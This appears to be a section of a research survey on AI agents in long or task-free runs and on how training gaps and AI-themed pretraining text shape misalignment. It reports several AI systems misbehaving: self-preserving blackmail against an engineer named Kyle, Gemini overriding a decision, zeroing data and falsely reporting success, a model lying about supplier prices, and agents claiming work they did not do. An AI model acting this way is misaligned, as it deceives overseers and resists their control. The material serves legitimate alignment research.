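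The rewards explanation accounts well for what agents spend time on. In the runs that Cim and colleagues studied, agents ran test after test once they had a solution. Testing makes a passing grade more likely, while deleting scratch files usually does not, though the agents' instructions may also have encouraged testing. Much of the code in SusVibes worked but was insecure, which a reward for working code alone might produce. But people who write programming tutorials also tend to concentrate on making the code work, so the missing-records explanation predicts much the same result.

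Task difficulty complicates all of these comparisons, because an agent that tries to do everything and fails without noticing will also make a false report, even if its training data, rewards and instructions were all good. Most wrong declarations in DevicesWorld involved more than a forgotten item, and removing 257 lines of old code from 16 files is hard for anyone.

No study seems to have varied the three factors separately. A suitable experiment would use an easy duty, such as deleting a temporary key after a program has used it, so that lack of skill could not explain failure. Researchers could train several identical copies of a model on the same main tasks. Some copies would see examples in which someone deletes the key, and others would see the same examples cut off just before that step. Within each group, the reward would depend on whether the key was deleted for only half of the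 copies. Every copy would then be tested on new tasks, with and without a request to delete the key.

If every copy deleted the key whenever the user asked, vague instructions would be the main cause of the omission. If only the copies trained on complete examples deleted it, and the reward made little difference, the missing records would matter most. If the reward made a difference even among copies whose examples never showed anyone deleting a key, what the graders checked would be a larger cause. The tasks would also need another kind of leftover, such as an open debugging connection, to test whether the agents had learned to clean up or only to delete keys.

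## Agents in long runs and after their tasks run out

Some jobs, such as restocking a shop or maintaining a program, have no last step. An agent doing such a job has to deal with the results of its own earlier decisions, and a short demonstration cannot show this. An agent may also have no job, because its task has ended or nobody has given it one.

### The vending machine that could not close

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It looked up products online, ordered them from wholesalers by email and told a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies. It also gave each product a reference price, typical sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). The simulation adjusted each day's sales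 for the weekday, the season and the weather.

A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the model received only the latest 30,000 at each step, so the agent also had a notepad and two databases. The agent's score was its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best run it tracked daily sales and worked out that the machine sold more at weekends, a pattern the person missed.

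Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. Sonnet believed its order had arrived when the goods were still on their way, so the second agent could not stock the machine and reported errors. Sonnet then searched for a support team that did not exist and wrote to imaginary executives. It also misremembered the rules, thinking that ten days without a sale would end the business. Eventually it announced that the business had closed.

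The simulation had no way to close the business, so it kept charging $2 a day. Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as a "cyber financial crime". Whenever it stopped using its tools, the software sent the same message telling it to continue its mission. Sonnet first replied that the business was dead, then wrote an imitation crime database entry that listed $24 as stolen, later sent a notice about the laws of physics, and finally sent an empty reply. By its own count, it still had $476 when it wrote the database entry, enough to start again.

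Other models made the same mistake of trying to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in the wholesaler's email, although the goods might not arrive until later that day. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then threatened the supplier with legal action every day, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's. It demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

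In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up, and after hundreds of messages it began to write about itself as a character in a story, "listlessly staring into the digital void". In the story, the character noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. The model then had the machine restocked and made some sales.

### Losing track or acting out a story

Backlund and Petersson considered whether the models failed because they had too much text to read. Across nine models, the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.167) with the average day sales stopped. Sonnet's memory filled up on day 51, but its sales didn't stop until day 102. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, more than three weeks before its memory filled up.

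Nine averages cannot rule out a modest effect. Most of the models stopped selling after their memory had filled and the software had begun dropping the oldest messages, so they might have lost information they needed. But GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory when Backlund and Petersson tested it with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens.

The breakdowns usually began with an ordinary mistake about timing. Stories about doomed businesses aren't needed to explain that mistake, but they and other dramatic text may help explain what the models did next. When a parcel hasn't come, people usually check again later, and hardly anyone writes about it. People more often write about missing parcels that led to complaints and threats of legal action. A model with several of its own unanswered demands in its history might then predict a stronger one, much as models make more arithmetic errors after a run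 of errors.

That can't be the whole explanation, since the models presumably learned from much the same web text and still reacted differently. o3-mini lost the format for calling tools, which is not a dramatic device in any story. The simulation also kept repeating the same instruction to a model that had stopped working, which gave it nothing new to respond to.

The logs show that the false belief came before the alarm, but not why Sonnet wrote to the FBI instead of checking the storeroom again. To find out, researchers could restart the run just after the first failed delivery, keeping the facts the same but rewriting the alarmed emails calmly. Backlund and Petersson did not try this. If Sonnet checked its stock in such a rerun, the tone of its own earlier emails was probably driving the escalation.

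### A harder version and newer models

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. A run covers a full simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

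By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models no longer broke down. They used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than any of these models made.

In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged roughly the reduced prices. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the figure up. Researchers can use the log to settle whether a figure meets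 this definition, which is a narrower question than why Sonnet wrote to the FBI.

A simulation log is also a poor guide to real use if the model recognises the simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which recognised the benchmark and recalled the pricing formula from the original paper. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a test. It placed small orders without wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and came 12th. The suspicion may have made it cautious, in which case it might run a real shop quite differently.

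### Coding agents that inherit their own code

Software makes it easier to measure how an agent copes with its own earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and then three more languages. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to rewrite much of it.

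At each checkpoint, a fresh session of the agent receives the new requirements and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests or later requirements. Under the standard prompt, its only instructions are to solve the problem and keep track of the other software its program needs.

None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Those tests include the ones from earlier checkpoints, so an early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. Without the repeated tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

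Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. What they call erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated:

mass of a function = C × √(lines of code)

erosion = (total mass of functions with C above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

C is the function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

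Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem with eight checkpoints, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240. The model handled seven options with seven nearly identical blocks of code and never moved the shared code into a separate function.

Code in 473 public Python projects had an average erosion of 0.34 and verbosity of 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects too, but at about a fifth of the agents' rate per step. The comparison of rates is rough because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project can be a much smaller change.

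Telling the agents to avoid bloated code made their initial code cleaner, but in most cases the code then deteriorated at about the same rate as it did without that instruction. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it passed only 9.2% of checkpoints.

In SlopCodeBench, the agents always built on their own code, so the benchmark can't show whether that code caused the later failures. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own. Their completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, and the drop appeared in all ten combinations of model and coding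 system.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found drops of up to 13.1% when agents built on agents' code instead of people's. Most of the drop came from earlier tests that the agents had left failing, not from code that was harder to work with, and many of the usual measures of maintainability did not explain it. Erosion may therefore matter less to the next agent than unfixed bugs, though it could still matter to a person who has to read the code.

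Missing records explain this less well than they explained forgotten scratch files, because public projects keep long histories of people tidying and repairing their code. Training on separate tasks, each graded when it ends, might better explain why agents neglect the next change, though none of these three studies tested that.

### Eighteen runs without a task

In Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, six models ran three times each with nothing to do.

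The prompt described the model as an "autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and told it to do what it wanted. Each run had ten cycles, and the model's last message in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. The model could store memories and write to a human operator, who replied briefly.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Wrote philosophy about itself |
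|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 began with ant colonies and then designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a repellent scent. It wrote a program to test the idea but could not run it, and found four bugs by working through the code step by step. In another run, Gemini wrongly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. Opus started one run with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session.

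The experiment's setup makes the consistency within models less striking. Szeider set the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, between 0 and 0.2, so similar runs from the same prompt were likely. Szeider also told the agents in the prompt that they "must proactively choose what to explore", which is close to giving them a task.

Szeider thinks the self-reflection most plausibly comes from training on human text, and does not claim that the models are conscious. The transcripts could not show whether they are. When Szeider had the six models rate how much experience the agent in each transcript had, from 1 to 10, one model could give a transcript a 1 and another could give it a 9.

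An agent based on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, made duller choices when Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let it set its own tasks in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a prime-number checker and several programs to recognise square numbers, all standard exercises for people learning to program. If it failed to record finishing a task, it often set itself the same one again. When the prompt encouraged it to explore, it often got stuck reading the same files. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such a model has probably never been trained to come up with tasks, only to solve them.

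### Reading the files and doing nothing

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put agents in a setting more like an office. They built four sets of files: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's staffing plan, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. Each set contained matters that needed attention, such as a pending review or a gap in the data. The files changed only when the agent changed them, so the agent could not be responding to new events.

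Ten models each had up to 50 turns per run. In 1,800 runs the prompt was open-ended, such as "Do what you want." or "You have no assigned task." In another 600, the task was to write a short text file summarising the files in the directory. Kozachek and Srivastava later added 600 runs with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing."

| Prompt | Read the records | Wrote something or set itself a task |
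|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| See what needs doing (nine models) | 90% | 19% |
| Write a summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

The agent was idle in 80.3% of the open-ended runs, meaning it wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time. It usually spent these runs reading. Across all 2,400 original runs, the agent spent more than a quarter of all turns on files it had already read.

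When given a definite task, the agents wrote the summary, but in half of the runs they did so without opening the records. Some may have taken the request to mean a list of the folder's contents, which does not require reading every file. Summarising unopened budgets is more serious, and resembles the false reports of success in the previous section.

### Whether idleness is a failure

If someone tells an assistant that it has no task, it is sensible for the assistant to leave a hospital's staffing records alone. A new employee in that position would ask what to do, but these agents couldn't, because none of their seven possible actions sent a message to a user. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, and Kozachek and Srivastava acknowledge that their method records such runs as inaction.

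But the agents could have stopped, because one of their seven actions ended the run. An agent with nothing to do and no one to ask has no reason to read the same budget a fifth time. The agent read the records, wrote nothing and then stopped in only 2.7% of open-ended runs. In 51.7%, it wrote no file and gave no sign of waiting for instructions or of deciding to leave the files alone, so it is hard to call its behavior restraint.

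Idleness is also harder to defend when the user asks what needs doing. Under that prompt, nine of the ten models named at least one outstanding matter in 59% of runs but worked on any in only 3.1%, though they could have put a list in a file. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on at least one in 87% of its runs, and in 35% it left a file that contradicted the records.

For some employers, that is worse than doing nothing. Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to choose a model for advising applicants, and picked Mistral-Small-2603. It was one of the least productive of the ten models, but none of the few files it wrote contradicted the records or consisted of filler.

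Most of the ten models were small or more than a year old, so the 80.3% is weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026. The prompt also matters. Claude Sonnet 4 kept busy in all three of Szeider's runs, where the prompt told it to explore, but produced something in only 32.2% of its open-ended runs among the office files. Even a clear task doesn't always prevent idleness. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee from the vending machine business, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

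Most post-training examples start with a request, so an agent without one may be in a situation its training hardly covers. Alternatively, it may have learned to wait for instructions, which would look the same in these logs. Letting the agent ask the user questions would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that had learned to wait should ask once and stop, while one in an unfamiliar situation would probably keep rereading the files.

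## Falling back on stories about AI where safety training has gaps

When post-training hardly covers an agent's situation, the agent may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Pretraining data includes a great deal of text about AI, from technical papers on what could go wrong to science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. If a model acts on expectations it picked up from that text, a gap in its post-training could lead to worse behavior than needlessly rereading the same files.

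In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and elsewhere described tests in which models may have fallen back on stories about AI. In one test, a model handles a company's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the messages that a man named Kyle is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4 models, sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. The scenario is deliberately dramatic. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who wanted results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers.

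The prompt has most of the elements of a story but no ending. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude took it for the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. The paper calls such expectations the pretraining prior. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, which taught the model how to answer a harmful request but gave it little guidance on what to do with Kyle's emails.

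### Three possible causes

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour. Claude's safety training might have rewarded it by accident. It might have been a side effect of other training, such as training in technical skills. Or the safety training might have left a gap, which the pretraining prior filled. They now think the gap was largely responsible.

Some of the evidence comes from changing the AI's name in a related test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. If safety training had taught the model a general rule against sabotage, the name should not have mattered. The model seems to have learned partly how a character called Claude behaves, and to apply this less when the character has a different name. However, the rate of misbehavior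 was quite high even under the name Claude.

This test does not show where the other characters' behaviour came from. Science fiction is one possible source, but a model might also treat an unfamiliar name as a role to play, and then pursue the goal in its instructions more single-mindedly. The model's written reasoning doesn't show which explanation is right. In one blackmail run, it called the threat "an ethical gray area" and argued that its directive to serve American interests came first. Either a character in a thriller or an agent that takes its instructions too literally might reason this way.

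The researchers also tried to change the prior directly. They took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. This shows that the prior affects behaviour in these tests, but not that it caused the original problem, since the stories might also offset a bad tendency that came from somewhere else.

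Finally, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model, using some of Anthropic's tasks for teaching harmless behaviour. Alignment improved during training, even in the version without special documents, which counts against the idea that safety training was rewarding blackmail. The experiment is a weaker test of the second explanation, because it left out the training in other skills that might have caused the side effect.

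Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found a different source for the blackmail in Gemini. Developers often train a new model on answers from another model, called the teacher. In a version of Gemini with only this kind of post-training, the blackmail came largely from the teacher. Replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with a different model's answers removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts did not. The teacher may have picked up the tendency from its own pretraining, so the two accounts are compatible. But the result shows that a model can get this behaviour from its post-training examples, even after developers have filtered out the visibly bad ones.

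### Examples close to the test and far from it

The obvious way to fill a gap in safety training is to add the missing situations to the training data. Kutasov and colleagues tested for three kinds of misbehavior: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of answers and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across the three tests.

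| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only answers that resist the temptation (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

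In every answer in the second and third rows, the model resists the temptation, so its actions are the same in both. To get the better answers, the researchers told the model in its prompt to think about the role of AI and to respect established rules, then deleted that instruction before training. In one of the ordinary answers, the model mostly discusses boat repairs and its assigned goals, and rejects sabotage in a sentence near the end. In one of the better answers, it works through its obligations, including the rule against falsifying records, and looks for a proper way to object to an unfair decision.

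In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. One user, who works on security for a power grid, asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and suggests letting the software take small, reversible steps by itself while people approve anything bigger. No example shows the model using tools or protecting itself, yet three million tokens of this advice improved test results as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the tests.

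Changing the topic was not enough, as the last row shows. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, training on the advice reduced misconduct only from 22% to 19%, less than training on the filtered dilemmas did. The ethical content of the answers seems to have mattered more than how closely the situations resembled the test.

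### Why the separate audits did not improve

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misalignment in the audit, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern: Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two Claude models also differ in other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

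The likely explanation is underspecification. If every training example contains a strong goal, a threat to that goal and a tempting piece of information, followed by a refusal, a model could fit the examples by learning not to abuse private information or by learning to refuse whenever those three elements appear together. Either model would pass a blackmail test, which contains the same elements, and only a test without them could distinguish the two. The researchers warn that training on examples that closely resemble a test can therefore hide misalignment without removing much of it.

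Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, use a model from economics to analyse a similar problem. A trainer dictates what an agent does in some states. The agent's preferences then shift, and it follows the new ones in all other states. The new preferences minimise a weighted average of two losses, one measured by the old preferences and one by the new.

In a simplified version, the ideal action is 0 everywhere and the agent starts with a bias of 10 everywhere. The trainer controls a fifth of the states and requires action a in them. If losses are squared distances and the two have equal weight, the agent's new bias b is:

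b = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × a

If the trainer requires the ideal action, a = 0, the agent behaves perfectly in the trained states but has a bias of 8 in the untrained ones. It would make no errors in a test that uses only trained states. Gao and Wolitzky show that the best training over-corrects. In this example, a trainer who wants to minimize the average squared error should require an action of about −5.5, which lowers the bias in the untrained states to 6.9.

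All this assumes that the agent has the same bias in every state. If its bias can vary in any way from state to state, training can change it in the trained states alone, and Gao and Wolitzky find that training then has no value elsewhere. Training a neural network can change its behaviour broadly or only in situations like the trained ones. In Anthropic's experiments, training on dilemmas close to the tests seems to have changed Claude's behaviour mainly in similar situations, while training on the advice changed it more widely.

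*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a gap in safety training can also expose behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, as well as the pretraining prior. It describes models with emergent misalignment from narrow training on bad examples. Further training on helpful and harmless chats made misaligned answers rarer on the standard test, but they persisted when the prompt set up a coding session, even after the largest amount of chat training. A return to bad behaviour outside chats is therefore not by itself evidence that science fiction caused it.

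### Teaching with documents

Developers can also change the prior by adding documents about AI before post-training. They can do this during midtraining, a stage near the end of pretraining or between pretraining and post-training.

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, papers and other documents discussing its constitution, and combined them with stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on this collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that afterwards received only general chat training. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. The earlier 22% is an average of three tests on the finished Claude Sonnet 4, so it is not comparable with the 65%.

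Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. These stories describe an AI's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions, and show it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers don't know whether showing those skills matters, or whether any stories about a kind AI would work as well. They found that the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

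The model did not fully absorb the new lessons into its own character. It answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the name test, in which the model seemed to know how Claude should behave but did not always behave that way itself.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how text about AI affects models when it is present from the start of pretraining. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI in the training data. For one model, they removed most of that text. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave either well or badly.

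The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had based the extra documents on 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
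|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made misaligned choices less common, which is direct evidence that such text affects a model's predictions of how an AI will act. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions without matching documents, unlike the effect of the extra bad examples.

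A model with no preference between the two choices would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary web text is weak evidence that web text gives a model a strong expectation of treachery. This small model may mostly have had no firm expectation either way until the good documents supplied one. If so, the shortage of accounts of an AI facing a hard choice and choosing well is a bigger problem with web text than its many stories about evil machines. Tice and colleagues make a similar point about the filtered model, which was trained on almost no text about AIs in such situations.

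All four models then had the same post-training on example answers and pairs of better and worse answers, including some about safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and their models were too small to test as agents.

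### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to fill both of those gaps. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, using example answers and reinforcement learning. They left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

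On the two-choice questions, the three versions scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The differences shrank as the tests became less like the documents. On most of the seven chat tests, the versions trained on good and on bad documents scored similarly. The agent tests gave models chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming problems, and the three versions' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly.

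Training on documents about bad behaviour sometimes seemed to help, whereas a model that simply copied the AIs in its training documents would have done worse. On every chat test, both versions with extra documents did at least as well as the version without them, and on one test the version with the bad documents did best. OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document might draw attention to the subject, making good behaviour easier to learn later. In Tice and colleagues' study too, the model trained on extra bad documents behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text.

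Blackmail was an exception. On a version of the Kyle scenario, both sets of documents improved behaviour substantially, the good ones more than the bad. This was also the only chat test on which reinforcement learning brought no improvement. OpenAI's result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's on the test closest to Anthropic's own.

### Documents that explain the examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) combined documents about a model spec (a developer's description of how a model should behave, like Claude's constitution) with later examples of good behaviour. The documents are meant to give the reasons for the behaviour, and the examples to show the model acting on them.

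In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two specs that explain the same taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One spec explains it by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on identical chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats fitted both values, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

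For blackmail-type tests, the spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The examples were single-turn chats without tools. Training on the documents and then the examples reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, left misconduct at 48% and 14%, respectively. Training on the documents alone left it much higher than training on both.

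Including reasons in the spec also made a difference. When the spec contained only rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify doing harm at a rate of 20%. Breaking the rules into more detailed ones lowered this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules lowered it to 2%.

The documents' advantage may shrink with enough later training. When Li and colleagues increased the training examples with written reasoning to as many as 80,000, Qwen3's misconduct fell to almost zero with or without the documents. Misconduct was then too rare to show whether the documents still helped, so a harder test would be needed.

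### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Documents | Later training | Main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Scenes written around test questions | Chats, including safety examples | Two-choice questions | 34% → 9% |
| OpenAI | The same collection | Reasoning, without safety examples | Chats and agent tasks | No significant average difference on agent tasks |
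| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussions of a constitution, and stories | General chats | Blackmail | 65% → 19% |
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a spec about self-preservation | Chats that follow the spec | Blackmail and similar dilemmas | 68% → 5%, 54% → 7% |

Later training probably explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI's models were trained on documents about good behaviour but not later on examples of it, much like the Qwen models that got the documents without the examples. If documents mainly affect what a model learns from its safety examples, they should have little effect when there are none. However, Anthropic's documents greatly reduced blackmail in models whose only later training was general chat, although that training may have included some safety examples.

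The documents also differ. The ones OpenAI used put various invented AIs in a predicament and show what each one chose. One is about a monitor called Astra, and a model trained on it has to infer that Astra's choice is relevant to its own choices. Anthropic's documents describe Claude's character at length and explain the reasons for it. But describing the model itself can't be essential, because Anthropic's first set of stories was about AI in general and still helped.

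The choice of tests may be the main reason the two companies' results differ. A story about an AI that accepts being switched off is obviously relevant to Kyle's emails, but much less relevant to an impossible programming problem where a model can pass the tests by cheating. Models probably learn that kind of cheating more from rewards than from fiction, and Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning it if its training encourages it. The results conflict much less if stories mainly affect behavior in situations that resemble stories.

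None of the studies changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. A direct test would give OpenAI's three models the same safety examples and then repeat all the agent tasks. If the model with the good documents then did better than the other two on blackmail but not on cheating, the choice of tests would be the better explanation. If it did better on both, the better explanation would be the missing safety examples.

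Training on material other than documents can also produce behaviour that carries over. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, and found improvements beyond the subjects used in training. Kutasov and colleagues got a small but significant improvement just by adding tool descriptions to their harmlessness chats and varying the instructions, though the model never needed the tools.

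### What the new stories leave out

Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests. But Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

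In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI company plans to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, and the agent running the experiment has objected and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered in 8 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2, but these three models always told the team.

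These Claude models had been trained on the new documents and advice, but in many runs the agent still overrode a decision that was not its to make. The training may have made them more open about doing so, though most of the other companies' models were open about it too. The rates are also a poor basis for ranking models, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario to provoke failures, especially from Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

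The scenario also matters here because it continues after the decision. In one run, Gemini secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros. After the job had run for three hours, Gemini had to write a routine status update. It reported success without mentioning the replacement, which it admitted only when the project leader asked direct questions. A test that stopped at the sabotage would have missed the false report that would have led the team to release the wrong model.

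Most of the other tests record only whether the agent takes the bait, and Tice and colleagues' documents are likewise built around a choice and the reasons for it. Many of Anthropic's stories are about ordinary difficult conversations rather than crises, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test what an agent does in the weeks after a crisis. If an agent refuses to blackmail Kyle and the company then postpones the wipe by a month, the agent still has to answer Kyle's emails, keep quiet about his affair and prepare notes for its replacement. A story that ends with the refusal gives no example of any of this.

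The agent may not need a story that shows what happens after the refusal. Advice about power grids changed how Claude treated Kyle, so a model that has learned good reasons may also apply them in the following month. But the coding agents that left out security checks could do some of them once told which were missing, so a model may know how to do something and still not do it unprompted. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on stories that end with the refusal and another on the same stories continued for several weeks, with the same total amount of text for each. Both copies would then work through a simulated month after a refusal, and the researchers would check the handover notes and how each copy treated Kyle.

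The documents might also have side effects. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a speculative post, argues that a more capable model might recognise that its makers had invented much of what it read about AI, and come to distrust them. A commenter replies that no experiment supports this and that developers could tell the model what the stories are for. The commenter also cites a 2025 study in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to whether models absorbed its claims. The post's author answers that the study used about 20 million tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues produced about 11 billion.

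## Adding the missing situations to training

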